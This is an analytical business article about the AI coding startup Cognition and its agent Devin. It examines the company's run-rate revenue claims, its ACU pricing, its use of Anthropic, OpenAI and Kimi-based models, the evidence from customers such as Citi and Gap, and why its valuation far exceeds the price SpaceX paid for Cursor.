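Part of the problem is that the term ARR has changed its meaning. It used to stand for annual recurring revenue, which customers had committed to pay under contracts lasting a year or more. Many AI companies now use it for annualised run-rate, which customers may not have committed to pay. Emergent, a startup whose AI builds software from plain-language requests, set off an argument in February 2026 by announcing $100 million of ARR eight months after it started. That figure was extrapolated from recent monthly usage, according to Outlook Business' *Revenue, Retention and Supernova Growth* (2026).

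Cognition's revenue figures may mix the two meanings. Reports of its September 2025 round used "annual recurring revenue", whereas the 2026 announcements use "run-rate revenue". The 2025 figures include a run-rate of $37 million in May and recurring revenue of $73 million in June, which would mean that sales almost doubled in two months at most. That could have happened, but a change of definition seems at least as likely. Comparisons between 2025 and 2026 are therefore less reliable than comparisons within 2026, when the label stayed the same.

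Other startups have used the term even more loosely. Some count contracts that customers have signed but not begun to pay for, and one investor had seen this inflate the figure by 70%, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in Sing Tao Headline's *AI初创爆收入造假骗局 创投基金为抢客视而不见 业界警告高估值长远必爆煲* (2026). A former employee of another startup said it counted year-long free trials as revenue, with the board's knowledge. None of these cases concerns Cognition, but if its $1.4 billion were inflated by 70%, the real figure would be about $820 million and the December multiple would be 95.

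Investors see the books and have their own money at stake, so they probably correct the numbers for their own use. But TechCrunch's sources accused some funds of keeping quiet in public so that their companies would look like runaway winners. On 28 October, the day of Business Insider's report, *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* (Chang, 2026) described founders and investors questioning whether companies clearly separate active business from contracts that have not yet produced sales. Earlier that month, AI stocks had fallen sharply after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than people had believed, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026).

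Leaks about Cognition's revenue have also been less accurate than leaks about its valuation. If the run-rate grew steadily between the May and September announcements, it would have been about $765 million on the August day when Bloomberg's sources put it near $1 billion. The sources may have rounded generously or counted something that Cognition leaves out.

The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* drew on previously unreported data and described revenue as surging. This gives the general picture a little outside support and makes it hard to believe that the growth is an accounting trick. How much of the growth will last depends largely on how customers pay.

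Customers on usage-based pricing can cut their bills the next month if they lose interest, whereas customers with fixed subscriptions keep paying until their contracts end. Overspending might also lead to cuts. Uber's technology chief said that heavy internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had pushed AI spending over budget, according to an interview in The Information that PYMNTS cited. Such spending makes the supplier's revenue grow quickly until the customer sets a limit. Cognition has not published how much of its revenue customers have committed to in advance, or how many customers leave.

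Prices can also fall. In December Cognition reported that the number of Devin pull requests merged each day had risen 95% since the September round, while the revenue run-rate had risen about 56%, so revenue per merged pull request fell by roughly a fifth. This is a crude measure, because Cognition also sells a code editor and security scans, and some pull requests are bigger than others. The company also made Devin sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient in the same period, which would explain part of the drop if customers received the savings. Lower prices may well increase usage, but usage now has to grow considerably faster than Cognition wants revenue to grow.

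### Nvidia as customer and possible investor

Cognition named the chipmaker Nvidia as a customer in September, when it wrote that Nvidia's engineers use Devin in chip design, and again in December. Nvidia may also own part of Cognition, but that is less certain.

Dina and SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (2026) both listed Nvidia among the investors in the September round. Cognition's own announcement, as it stood on 14 September, names 38 investors but not Nvidia. The best evidence that Nvidia did invest is a notice from Cognition's law firm, Latham & Watkins, dated 8 September, which lists the same 38 names in the same order, followed by Nvidia.

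An early version of the announcement probably included Nvidia before Cognition removed the name, which would explain why two news sites and the law firm all had it on the first day. Cognition may have removed it because Nvidia preferred not to appear, because the investment was not final, or because the name was a mistake that everyone copied. Nvidia probably invested, but Cognition's published list does not confirm it, and the amount is unknown.

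The question matters because an investor that is also a customer can, in effect, give a company money that the company then counts partly as revenue. Nvidia's position would be especially complicated because Cognition also rents a cluster of Nvidia servers, according to a report by The Information relayed by Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine. Dina said such an arrangement is not improper but makes the quality of the revenue harder to judge from outside. At December's multiple of 56, each $10 million that Nvidia spends on Devin in a year corresponds to about $560 million of valuation. But even $50 million a year would be less than 4% of Cognition's run-rate, so Nvidia would have to spend far more than that to explain much of the growth.

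## What do customers buy from Cognition, and why not buy it from Anthropic or OpenAI?

Customers mostly pay Cognition for finished pieces of software work, which their own engineers then accept or reject. Cognition's agent, Devin, does much of its reasoning with models bought from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Cognition argues that an independent firm can combine the best models from several developers and fit them into a large company's systems. Its growth since May suggests that many buyers agree, at least for now. But most of the published evidence on Devin's results comes from Cognition and its customers, and hardly any of it compares Devin with Claude Code or Codex.

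### One task from start to finish

Suppose an online shop's checkout page starts rejecting valid discount codes. An engineer can assign the bug to Devin by describing it in a chat. A team can also set up triggers, which Cognition calls Devin Automations, so that an event in Slack (a workplace messaging service), GitHub (where many companies store their code) or Linear (a task tracker) starts the work automatically.

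Devin starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which runs in a data centre and not on the engineer's laptop. It copies the shop's code there, reads the relevant files and makes a plan. Then it edits the code, runs it, and can open the checkout page in a web browser to see whether the discount now applies. Next, it runs the test suite, a set of automatic checks for whether a change has broken something else. If a check fails, Devin can revise the code and try again. A mistake at this stage stays on the virtual machine, unless the company has given Devin access to its live systems.

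Finally, Devin opens a pull request. An engineer reads the proposed change and merges it, rejects it or asks for revisions. The session sleeps in the meantime and wakes when it receives a new message, so a reviewer's comment the next morning can restart the work.

The quality of the original request matters a lot. On Anthropic's page about Cognition as a customer, Cognition's staff define success as a "well-scoped ticket" that ends in a merged pull request. Someone who understands the system usually has to scope the ticket, and Cognition's bill doesn't include that person's time. The staff also say much of their engineering goes into noticing when an agent has gone off track and steering it back. With older models, work quality often declined over a long task, and some attempts failed.

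The clothing retailer Gap uses Devin to look for problems as well as fix them. According to Gap Inc., in a process called "site scan", Devin and the company's other agents watch its shopping sites for signs that users are struggling, trace the cause and write a tested fix. Engineers review each fix and publish it. *After a week of outages that put IT resiliency to the test* (Kell, 2026) gives the example of a TikTok Shop landing page that wrongly blocked shoppers from Gap's site.

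Cognition also sells the technology in several other forms. Devin Desktop, formerly the Windsurf editor, is for engineers who want to write code on their own computers with AI help. Devin Bots, which Cognition launched this autumn and describes as its fastest-growing product, continuously maintain a whole area of software. A Bot might keep an Android app's features level with those of the iPhone version, or keep 99% of a service's responses under 150 milliseconds. Devin Security scans code for security flaws. About a fifth of all Devin sessions now involve security work, and the number of scans grew fivefold in the two months before the December announcement.

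### How Cognition charges

Individuals and small teams pay a subscription. Cognition cut the entry price from $500 a month to $20 with Devin 2.0, according to VentureBeat. In August 2026, a product profile by Amplifying listed a free plan, a Pro plan at $20 a month, a Max plan at $200 and a Teams plan from $80, with full seats at $40 each.

Since March 2026, these plans have included a daily and weekly allowance of tokens, the word fragments in which AI developers measure usage, according to eesel AI's *Devin Fusion pricing*. Cheaper models use up the allowance more slowly. Paying customers who run out can buy more at the price the model's developer charges for direct access. Cognition apparently makes money on that extra usage only if the developer gives it a discount or the customer picks one of Cognition's own models.

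Large companies pay in Agent Compute Units, or ACUs, at a rate set in each contract. Cognition's *Billing* page, as it stood in January 2026, describes the ACU as a measure of Devin's work. The count depends on the number and complexity of Devin's actions, including planning, reading code, using the browser and running programs. Time on the virtual machine typically adds a small fraction, and waiting for a person to reply or a test suite to finish adds almost nothing. A more expensive model uses more ACUs for the same work. Sessions on Windows machines use about 9% more than those on Linux, according to *What Are Devin ACUs*.

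Under this system, customers pay for the work Devin does, whether or not it succeeds. If Devin fixes the discount bug on its first attempt, the shop pays for a short session. If it tries ten approaches and the engineer rejects the last one, the shop pays much more and gets nothing. Charging per merged pull request would move that risk to Cognition, but it would also give Cognition a reason to have Devin split its work into many small changes.

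Devin's billing unit, the ACU, is also hard to compare with other vendors' prices. eesel AI, itself a software vendor, found no published dollar price for an ACU and called this opacity the most repeated complaint about Devin's pricing. A bank can look up what Anthropic charges per million tokens, but it can't easily work out how many tokens an ACU represents. That gives Cognition some room to keep part of the savings when models get cheaper, though large customers that track the cost of each finished task would probably notice.

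### Which models do the work

Devin can run on many models, and Cognition adds new ones within days or weeks of release. In June 2026 the options included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Cognition's *Update on Claude Fable 5 in Devin* (2026). Co-founder Walden Yan told Anthropic that the company runs a long set of tests on a new model before switching Devin to it, partly to preserve the behaviour users are used to.

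FrontierCode, one of Cognition's tests, grades models on the quality of their code and on whether an engineer could merge it. Cognition's *Claude Opus 5 is now available in Devin* (2026) describes it as a proprietary benchmark. Cognition therefore designs and scores the test while selling one of the products being tested.

Customers can also choose Fusion, a mode that uses two models for one task. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, plans and reviews the work. A cheaper model does most of the routine steps, such as editing files and running commands.

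In Fusion, the main agent and its cheaper "sidekick" each keep their own cached record as the task proceeds, according to eesel AI's *Devin Fusion*, so neither has to start from scratch when it takes over. This saves money because model developers charge much less for cached text, which a model has recently processed and stored. Simply sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model works badly on long tasks, because after each switch the new model has to process everything that has happened so far without that discount.

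Cognition published these FrontierCode results after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, an update to its Fable 5 model:

| Setup | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.8 | $5.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.6 | $2.68 |
| Devin Fusion | 63.2 | $1.43 |

The scores are nearly the same, but the cost fell by 76% from the first row to the last. Most of the saving came from Cognition's supplier, Anthropic, whose update accounts for $3.16 of the $4.41. Companies that buy from Anthropic directly could get much of that $3.16 too. Cognition's Fusion saved the other $1.25, which still cut the remaining cost by 47%.

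Customers may save less on real work than on benchmarks. Fable 5.1 cut the cost per task by 54% on FrontierCode, but Cognition told customers to expect savings of only 10% to 25% from the update. It gave no such estimate for Fusion in that comparison, though when Fusion came out, it had reported savings of about 35% on its own benchmark. Adi (2026), in *Devin Fusion review*, called the design clever and the cost reasoning correct, but warned that the numbers came from the vendor.

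### The Chinese model underneath

Cognition also has its own models, named SWE after "software engineering", which it makes by training existing models further. It built SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, meaning that its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the trained parameters. This is a sensible shortcut for a company of Cognition's size because training a frontier model from the start costs far more.

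The models available to build on have become very good. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page reports that its next-generation model scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, another coding test, K3 scored 67.5, behind Fable 5 at 70.0 and Sol at 73.0. On SWE-Marathon it scored 42, ahead of Fable 5 at 35 and Sol at 39. These are Moonshot's own measurements, but they suggest that a company can now get close to frontier coding ability without buying it from Anthropic or OpenAI.

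The parameters are public, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own servers. Using a Kimi model doesn't require sending a customer's code to Moonshot or to China. Moonshot also can't withdraw a model it has already published, though it could stop publishing new ones.

The more serious worry is behaviour the model learned in its original training. Cognition wrote on the social network X that "concerns about Chinese base models are real". By Cognition's count, Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. Cognition says it trained SWE-1.7 specifically to be trustworthy. It deserves credit for admitting the problem and publishing a number, but it is again testing its own product. Nobody can read a model's parameters the way an engineer reads code, so tests can find bad behaviour but can't prove that none is left.

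Using Chinese base models could affect Cognition's sales because its customers include NASA, the US Navy and several large banks. A customer that objects to these models can pick an American one in Devin, but would probably save less. If the US government barred its suppliers from using Chinese base models, Cognition would have to build its own models on a different base or rely more on Anthropic and OpenAI.

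### Does Devin work?

In the best-known early test of Devin, published in January 2025, three researchers at Answer.AI, a small research lab, tried it on 20 tasks over a month. Devin completed 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. The researchers couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. That was arguably the bigger problem, because a tool that fails predictably is still useful for other tasks.

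With only 3 successes in 20 tasks, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The test is also weak evidence about Devin in late 2026, which runs on much stronger models. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, has tried nearly every Claude model inside Devin, and Fable 5 was the first he would trust to leave running overnight. Alberti and Anthropic both have products to sell, but his remark also concedes that he wouldn't have trusted the earlier Claude models he tried to run overnight.

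The most impressive recent evidence comes from Citi. In December Cognition wrote that the bank had deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers, "driving 30% savings in tech vendor spend", and cited the transcript of Citi's third-quarter earnings call. The numbers match EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026* (2026), which reports that Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said on the call that spending on technology vendors had fallen 30% from a year earlier. Fraser also said that the initiative was helping Citi keep more work inside the company. Executives can get into legal trouble for misleading investors on such calls, so this is much better evidence than a quotation on a vendor's website.

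The word "driving" is more doubtful. Citi started using Devin in July 2025, so the timing fits, but the bank was also restructuring in other ways. finanzen.at's *Citigroup* (2026), a summary of the same call on 13 October, mentions job cuts across corporate functions as well as automated coding software that lets engineers do work in-house. Citi may have cancelled some vendor contracts because of Devin and others to cut spending. The net saving is also smaller than the fall in vendor spending, because Citi has to pay Cognition and the engineers who now do the vendors' work.

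Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, has projected that Citi could save about $1.5 billion in 2026, but the bank has not reported such a saving. Wu also said that customers' own analyses usually put the return on Devin at 6 to 15 times what they spent, with an average of about 12. Cognition claims a return of more than 20 times for Citi, its showcase customer.

If Cognition calculated the return from Wu's $1.5 billion, a return of 20 times would mean Citi pays $75 million a year. That is about $5,400 for each of the 14,000 engineers, or $450 a month, roughly eleven times the price of a full seat on the Teams plan. It would also be about 5% of Cognition's run-rate revenue. At the average return of 12 times, Citi would pay $125 million, or 9% of run-rate revenue. Either way, one bank may matter a great deal to Cognition's growth, but these rough estimates depend on Wu's projection.

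The evidence for Gap's result is weaker. Cognition wrote that Gap had "recovered millions in sales" and linked to Kell's article in Fortune, where Gap's technology chief, Sven Gerjets, says faults can add up to "multi-million-dollar problems". The claim about recovered sales comes from a press release in which Gap Inc. calls it an estimate. Gap did not explain its method, and any such estimate requires guessing how long each fault would have lasted without Devin.

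The amount is plausible, though. Gap handles more than 1,500 orders a minute at its peak. At an assumed average of $70 an order, a complete outage at peak would cost about $105,000 a minute, or about $3 million in half an hour. So "millions" could come from preventing one such outage or from fixing many small faults sooner. The dates are also slightly inconsistent. Kell reported that Gap had used Devin for roughly half a year, while Cognition put the rollout at less than three months. They can both be right if Gap began with the small trial Kell describes.

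Cognition's other customer stories are harder to assess. In May Cognition wrote that Mercedes-Benz had cut a project to modernise old software from eight months to eight days, and that Itaú, Latin America's largest bank, fixes 70% of security vulnerabilities automatically with Devin. If eight months was the original plan, the comparison is between an estimate and a result, and software estimates are often poor. Itaú's 70% could be mostly simple updates or could include serious flaws. An engineer at Mercor, an AI startup, called a productivity gain of "10 to 15 times" a lower bound, but people are bad at judging their own productivity, and Cognition chose which engineer to quote.

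Merged pull requests nearly doubled between the September and December rounds, but the count measures volume rather than value, since an agent can split one job into five pull requests. Automatic triggers and Bots probably also raise the count by producing many small maintenance changes that nobody would have requested individually. The count is still somewhat useful, because a person usually has to accept each change. It would be much more informative if Cognition also published how many of Devin's pull requests customers reject and how many merged ones they later undo.

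This evidence makes it very likely that Devin does useful work at large companies. Banks don't usually extend a tool to 14,000 engineers if it fails 14 times out of 20. But Citi compared Devin with outside contractors, and Gap compared it with slower repairs by its own staff, so neither result shows that Devin is better than Claude Code or Codex. To find out, a company could randomly assign a few hundred similar tasks to the three agents, have the same engineers review the results without knowing which agent produced them, and count how many changes were still in use three months later.

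### Can the suppliers undercut Cognition?

The worry is that Anthropic can undercut Cognition on price. Suppose a task uses $10 worth of Claude at Anthropic's list price, and running the model costs Anthropic $5. Cognition might charge $12 and keep $2 for its other expenses. Anthropic can sell the same work through Claude Code for $9 and keep $4. If the two products are equally good, customers should move to the cheaper one, and Cognition can't match the price without losing money.

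If Fusion cuts the $10 bill by 47%, as it did on Cognition's benchmark, Cognition pays $5.30 and can also charge $9, which leaves it $3.70. Anthropic could pair its own large and small models in the same way, but it is unlikely to offer customers a mixture that includes OpenAI's models or a descendant of Kimi. The most convincing part of Cognition's argument for independence is that it can use whichever model is best value for each part of the job.

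The advantage may not last, because others can copy it. Anyone can get Kimi's parameters, and Cursor, a rival maker of coding tools, built a model on an earlier version. Fusion also saves less money as models get cheaper. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 only weeks after Fable 5, and it came close to Fable's level on FrontierCode at half the cost. In Cognition's table, Fusion saves $1.25 a task, which is what an engineer at $100 an hour costs for 45 seconds. A slightly clearer pull request would be worth more than that. A customer that runs millions of tasks will still care about the total bill, but most customers probably care more about how much of the work their engineers have to redo.

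Cheaper models help Cognition too, because they reduce its costs and make it worthwhile to automate jobs that used to be too small. But customers may expect Cognition to pass on the full saving. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their prices, so a large buyer can see roughly how much the underlying models have dropped in price and ask for a matching cut at its next contract renewal.

Suppliers could also restrict Cognition's access to their models. On 12 June 2026 Cognition removed Claude Fable 5 from its products after the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to the model. It brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, so its customers were without the best Claude model for almost three weeks. But the episode also supports Cognition's case, because Devin kept working with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Users of Claude Code would have had only Anthropic's other models. A large company could get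 similar protection by buying both Claude Code and Codex, but it would then have to connect, secure and monitor two systems.

Anthropic seems happy to supply Cognition for now. It has published at least two flattering articles about the company, and it earns money from every Devin session that runs on Claude without having to sell to the final customer. Cutting off a fast-growing buyer would mostly send that money to OpenAI. Anthropic's incentive to keep supplying Cognition weakens as Cognition moves more of its work to cheaper models and its own, because Anthropic then earns less from each task. A supplier could also hurt Cognition while still selling to it, by giving its own agent new models a few weeks early or offering large customers discounts that Cognition doesn't get.

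Cognition's other argument is that large companies need more than a model. Their code is often decades old and poorly documented, and it runs on systems that only a few employees understand. Cognition says its staff work alongside customers, and over the year to September it opened offices in Washington, Tokyo, Singapore, London, São Paulo and Madrid. The consulting firms Infosys and Cognizant have built Devin into the services they sell. Anthropic and OpenAI can also hire staff to work with customers, so Cognition has only a head start. That still helps, because a bank that has spent a year approving Devin's access to its systems won't want to repeat the process to save 10%.

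Cognition's run-rate revenue almost tripled between May and December, while Claude Code and Codex were both on sale. This suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet taking its customers on a large scale. But spending on coding agents was rising quickly everywhere, so Cognition could have grown this fast and still lost market share. Many companies also use several agents, and a customer that spends more on Devin this year may be increasing its spending on Claude Code even faster.

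The risk probably differs a lot between customers. A developer on the $20 plan can switch to Claude Code in an afternoon, and Cognition's model-switching and consulting are worth little to someone working alone. Citi would need many months to replace Devin across 14,000 engineers, and it would have to retrain them and rebuild any automatic triggers they had set up. But a credible offer from Anthropic or OpenAI would be enough for Citi to get a lower price from Cognition without switching.

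## Why did investors offer so much, so soon after the last round?

Revenue growth explains most of the rise in price since September. If investors had kept paying September's multiple of revenue, Cognition's valuation would have risen from $48 billion to about $75 billion by December, close to the $78 billion they paid. The high multiple itself is harder to explain, as is an offer after only seven weeks. The sale of Cursor, Cognition's largest independent rival, probably made investors keener, but SpaceX paid far less per dollar of revenue than Cognition's investors did. The speed probably has more to do with Cognition's existing investors, who could see its results and already owned shares that a new round would make more valuable on paper.

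### What SpaceX paid for Cursor

On 21 April 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, announced that it could buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for joint work. SpaceX went public on 12 June, confirmed the purchase four days later and completed it on 14 August, according to Europa Press's *SpaceX formaliza la adquisición de Cursor por 52.000 millones* (2026). The price was about double Cursor's last formal valuation, $29.3 billion in November 2025.

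Cursor's revenue grew so quickly that the multiple depends heavily on the date. The revenue figures below come from *Ovaj startup dosegnuo je četiri milijarde dolara godišnjeg prihoda*, a Croatian version of Forbes' own reporting. The article cites a person familiar with the business for the June figure.

| Date in 2026 | Cursor's run-rate revenue | $60bn as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| February | $2bn | 30 |
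| Late April | $3bn | 20 |
| Early June | over $4bn | under 15 |

Cursor's own figures offer a partial check on Forbes's. Cursor told Reuters in June that it had about $2.6 billion of annualised revenue from businesses (*SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal*, 2026). In late May it told Forbes that businesses provided 75% of its revenue. Together these imply total annualised revenue of about $3.5 billion, which is between Forbes's April and June figures.

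The two sides set the price in April, so 20 times revenue is probably the fairest multiple to use. Granda (2026), in *SpaceX x Cursor*, an analyst note from the data firm PitchBook, calculated 30 from the $2 billion figure. By June revenue had grown by a third and the price hadn't changed, so SpaceX was getting a better deal. Walking away would also have cost SpaceX $10 billion in fees, so completing the purchase meant spending an extra $50 billion. We can infer from its decision only that SpaceX thought owning Cursor was worth at least $50 billion.

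SpaceX also paid entirely in its own shares. Cursor's owners received 389 million of them, at about $154 each. The shares had closed at $192.46 on 15 June (Lazarus, 2026, *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition*), so they had lost about a fifth of their value by August. The contract fixed the price in dollars, so SpaceX had to give Cursor's owners about 25% more shares than it would have at June's price. Even so, those shares amounted to only about 3% of SpaceX.

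If the SpaceX shares used to buy Cursor were overpriced, Cursor effectively sold for less than $60 billion. In April Granda valued SpaceX's rocket and satellite business at about $1.5 trillion and called the rest of an expected $2 trillion valuation "narrative premium". The August share price also valued SpaceX at about $2 trillion. If investors had given the AI business no value, the shares that bought Cursor would have been worth about $45 billion. That assumption is extreme, but it shows why a price paid in shares is weaker evidence of a company's value than one paid in cash.

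### Can anything justify paying more for Cognition?

With an estimated revenue run-rate of $1.16 billion, Cognition would have been worth about $23 billion in late October at 20 times revenue, or $35 billion at 30 times. The bidders offered valuations of at least twice the higher figure, so they clearly weren't applying Cursor's multiple.

Cognition wasn't growing faster than Cursor, so faster growth doesn't justify the offers. Cursor's revenue doubled between February and early June, or roughly 20% a month. Cognition's grew about 19% a month between May and September and about 17% a month after that, from a much smaller base.

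Investors may have expected Cognition's growth to last longer than Cursor's, but it is hard to see why the products of the two AI developers they both compete with would threaten Cursor much more than Cognition. Forbes reported that Cursor went into a kind of "war mode" after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and Lazarus wrote that Silicon Valley had been preparing Cursor's obituary in the spring. But Cognition also buys much of its computing intelligence from both developers.

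The two companies also have somewhat different customers, but this explains only a little of the gap. Cursor began as a code editor for individual programmers, who can cancel a subscription whenever they like, while Cognition concentrates on large companies. Even if we count only Cursor's $2.6 billion of business revenue, SpaceX paid just 23 times that amount.

Gross margin could matter more. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimated that Cursor had only just started making a gross profit in April. A company that keeps half of each dollar of revenue deserves a much higher multiple than one that keeps a few cents. If Cognition's gross margin were far above Cursor's, that would explain much of the gap, but we can't tell from run-rate revenue whether it is.

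Part of the gap comes from comparing two kinds of price. SpaceX paid for every Cursor share, whereas Cognition's valuation applies the price of a small block of protected shares to the whole company. If this makes the headline valuation roughly 30% to 44% too high, December's multiple of 56 would fall to about 39 to 43, still around twice the multiple SpaceX paid.

A closer comparison is the private round Cursor was reportedly raising before the SpaceX deal, for $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation. Granda calculated that valuation as 25 times revenue, though it was about 17 times if revenue had already reached $3 billion. A month later, investors paid 53 times revenue for Cognition. Both were private rounds in the same market, so the way SpaceX structured its purchase can't explain the difference.

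Investors may have valued Cognition on its chance of winning a huge market rather than on a multiple of its revenue. Andrew Sugrue, a founding partner of the investment firm Avenir, told Bloomberg that AI for writing code was "the largest market of AI" and the fastest growing, and that Cognition had the best-positioned team. If two companies have an equal chance of winning the same enormous market, they should have similar valuations even if one has three times the revenue. On this view, $60 billion for Cursor and $78 billion for Cognition are not far apart. The assumption of equal chances is weak, though, because a company with three times the revenue and similar growth would normally look more likely to win.

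Scarcity probably explains more. Once SpaceX owned Cursor, a fund that wanted a large stake in an independent coding company had few options. Buying shares in Anthropic or OpenAI also means investing in their other businesses. Granda told Fortune that SpaceX had a defensive motive, because owning Cursor ensured that no rival could. But scarcity raises the price without adding revenue, and the premium can disappear if another good coding company comes along.

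The sale may also have improved Cognition's business. Granda thought Cursor's greatest strength was letting customers use whichever AI model worked best, and warned that SpaceX would presumably push them towards its own model, Grok. A bank that wanted to keep its choice of models would then have a reason to look at Devin. This is plausible, but Cognition's revenue doesn't clearly support it, because the monthly growth rate was slightly lower after September than before.

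The dates also limit how much the Cursor deal can explain. Bloomberg has reported that investor interest in Cognition picked up after SpaceX announced its option on 21 April. But Bloomberg reported talks at a $25 billion valuation on 23 April, so some of them had almost certainly started before the announcement. Cursor's price also did not change between September and December. The sale may have helped convince investors that a coding company could be worth tens of billions of dollars, but they already knew that when they invested at a $48 billion valuation.

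### Did SpaceX try to buy Cognition too?

Bloomberg reported on 19 August that SpaceX had approached Cognition about a takeover and that Cognition did not engage, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Five days after buying Cursor for $60bn, SpaceX tried to buy Cognition*. Bloomberg added that the two companies were still discussing ways to work together, possibly including the use of SpaceX's computing capacity.

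The same day, Wu replied on X that the company was "not for sale and we haven't been talking". Stanciuc quoted only those words, but the full text of the post, in KultureGeek's *Le CEO de Cognition dément toute tentative de rachat* (2026), begins with a more direct denial, "This is not true".

Both accounts say that Cognition wasn't selling, but they seem to differ on whether SpaceX approached the company at all. Wu seems to deny the approach when he writes "This is not true", though he may have been objecting to some other part of the report. The rest of his post is consistent with SpaceX making a proposal that Cognition ignored.

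They also differ on whether the companies were in contact. Taken literally, Wu's remark that "we haven't been talking" rules out discussions about computing as well as a sale. But Wu may have meant only talks about a sale, which is how a Chinese news report, 财联社's *SpaceX持续瞄准AI编程赛道 据称曾洽谈再收购一家初创公司* (2026), translated the remark.

In December, Bloomberg again stated without qualification that SpaceX had approached Cognition, so its editors evidently still trusted their sources. Most likely, someone acting for SpaceX sounded out Cognition without success. The date of the approach is less clear. Bloomberg's original report came five days after the Cursor purchase closed, and the approach may have come earlier, although Stanciuc's headline dates the approach itself to five days after the closing.

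SpaceX had good reasons to be interested. Its AI business had sold little to companies, and Musk told staff in August that SpaceX "must succeed on the software front", according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Cognition already had large corporate customers, and Bloomberg's sources said its commercial progress was part of the attraction.

The report's timing was also useful to Cognition, which announced its September round about three weeks later. Investors tend to bid higher when they think someone might buy the whole company, because a takeover is one way to cash out. There is no evidence that anyone leaked the approach to raise bids, and Wu's denial counts against the idea that Cognition was trying to exploit it.

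By December, the prospect of a takeover was a much weaker reason to invest. Suppose SpaceX had bought Cognition for $60 billion, the price of Cursor, soon after the September round. The September investors would have made 25%. After the December round, the same sale would have made the new investors' 3.8% worth $2.3 billion, less than the $3 billion they had paid. With a plain refund right, they would have taken their money back and made nothing. They needed a buyer willing to pay well over $78 billion and a founder willing to sell. Wu had said in May that the $1 billion raised that month allowed Cognition to remain independent.

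### Why existing investors kept buying

Most of the interest in November came from existing backers, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina relayed. Existing backers also led the December round, and they had at least two ordinary reasons to buy more.

The simplest explanation is that the investors had information the public lacked. Large investors in a startup usually receive regular financial reports, and some sit on its board. In late October the public knew only that Cognition had passed $1 billion in run-rate revenue a month earlier. An investor with the latest accounts could see whether growth had continued, how many customers had left and how much cash the company was spending.

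With revenue growing 17% a month, a fund that waits six months pays about 2.6 times as much for the same shares if the multiple stays the same. An investor who trusts the growth therefore wants to bid before Cognition starts looking for money. Applying September's multiple to the estimated revenue for 28 October gives a valuation of about $62 billion, so the $48 billion price was badly out of date after 50 days. But a fund that waits also learns whether the growth was real, and it loses much less money if it wasn't.

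Existing investors also buy to keep their percentage of the company. A fund that owned 1% of Cognition after the May round and bought nothing more would have had 0.96% after September and 0.92% after December. To stay at 1%, it would have had to buy 1% of each new round, about $20 million in September and $30 million in December. Those amounts are small compared with its original stake, worth $260 million, and early investors often negotiate the right to buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage.

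A new round at a higher price also raises the reported value of the shares investors already own, because funds usually value a private holding by reference to the latest round. A share bought in May was valued at 1.77 times its purchase price by September and 2.76 times by December. A fund that invested $100 million in May could therefore report a holding of about $276 million seven months later, although it would receive no cash until it sold.

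A fund that already owns shares in a company has little reason to bargain when it buys more. Suppose a fund owns 3% of Cognition before the December round and invests another $300 million. The table compares the real pre-money valuation of about $75 billion with a lower one of $60 billion, with $3 billion raised in both cases.

| Pre-money valuation | Fund's stake after the round | Reported value of the stake |
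|---|---|---|
| $60bn | 3.33% | $2.10bn |
| $75bn | 3.27% | $2.55bn |

At the higher price, the fund gets 0.06% less of the company, a difference worth about $50 million at the December valuation. But it can report that its existing stake is worth $450 million more, which makes it easier to raise its next fund. A newcomer investing the same $300 million has no existing stake to mark up, so it has a strong reason to push for a $60 billion valuation.

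A price set by existing investors is weaker evidence of what a company is worth than one set by a new investor. Cognition named no new investors in December, so the public can't tell whether any accepted the price.

Investors probably didn't offer this price just to make their existing shares look more valuable. Fund managers make most of their money by selling at a profit, and inflated reports don't help with that. When insiders prop up a struggling company, they usually invest a small amount at a flat or lower price. Here, five separate firms led a $3 billion purchase at a share price 56% higher than in September. Avenir alone has invested about $1 billion over all its rounds, so it would suffer a large loss if Cognition failed. Outsiders can't calculate Avenir's gain because they don't know how much of that sum it invested before prices rose.

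Sugrue also gave Bloomberg a more specific reason to expect growth. He thinks customers will increasingly use Devin to rewrite website code so that it can withstand cyberattacks, particularly ones that use AI. If he is right, companies will have to repair a lot of old software quickly, which is the kind of work Devin does. But he expects them to use coding assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic for this too, so this is a weak reason to pay more for Cognition than for Cursor.

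### Was the whole market like this?

Cognition's rounds were getting closer together. The gap was 261 days between the rounds of September 2025 and May 2026, then 104 days, then 86. Investors were also willing to reprice at least one other coding company within months. Cursor was reportedly in talks at $50 billion five months after its round at $29.3 billion, an increase of 71%, though Cognition's pace in the second half of 2026 was faster.

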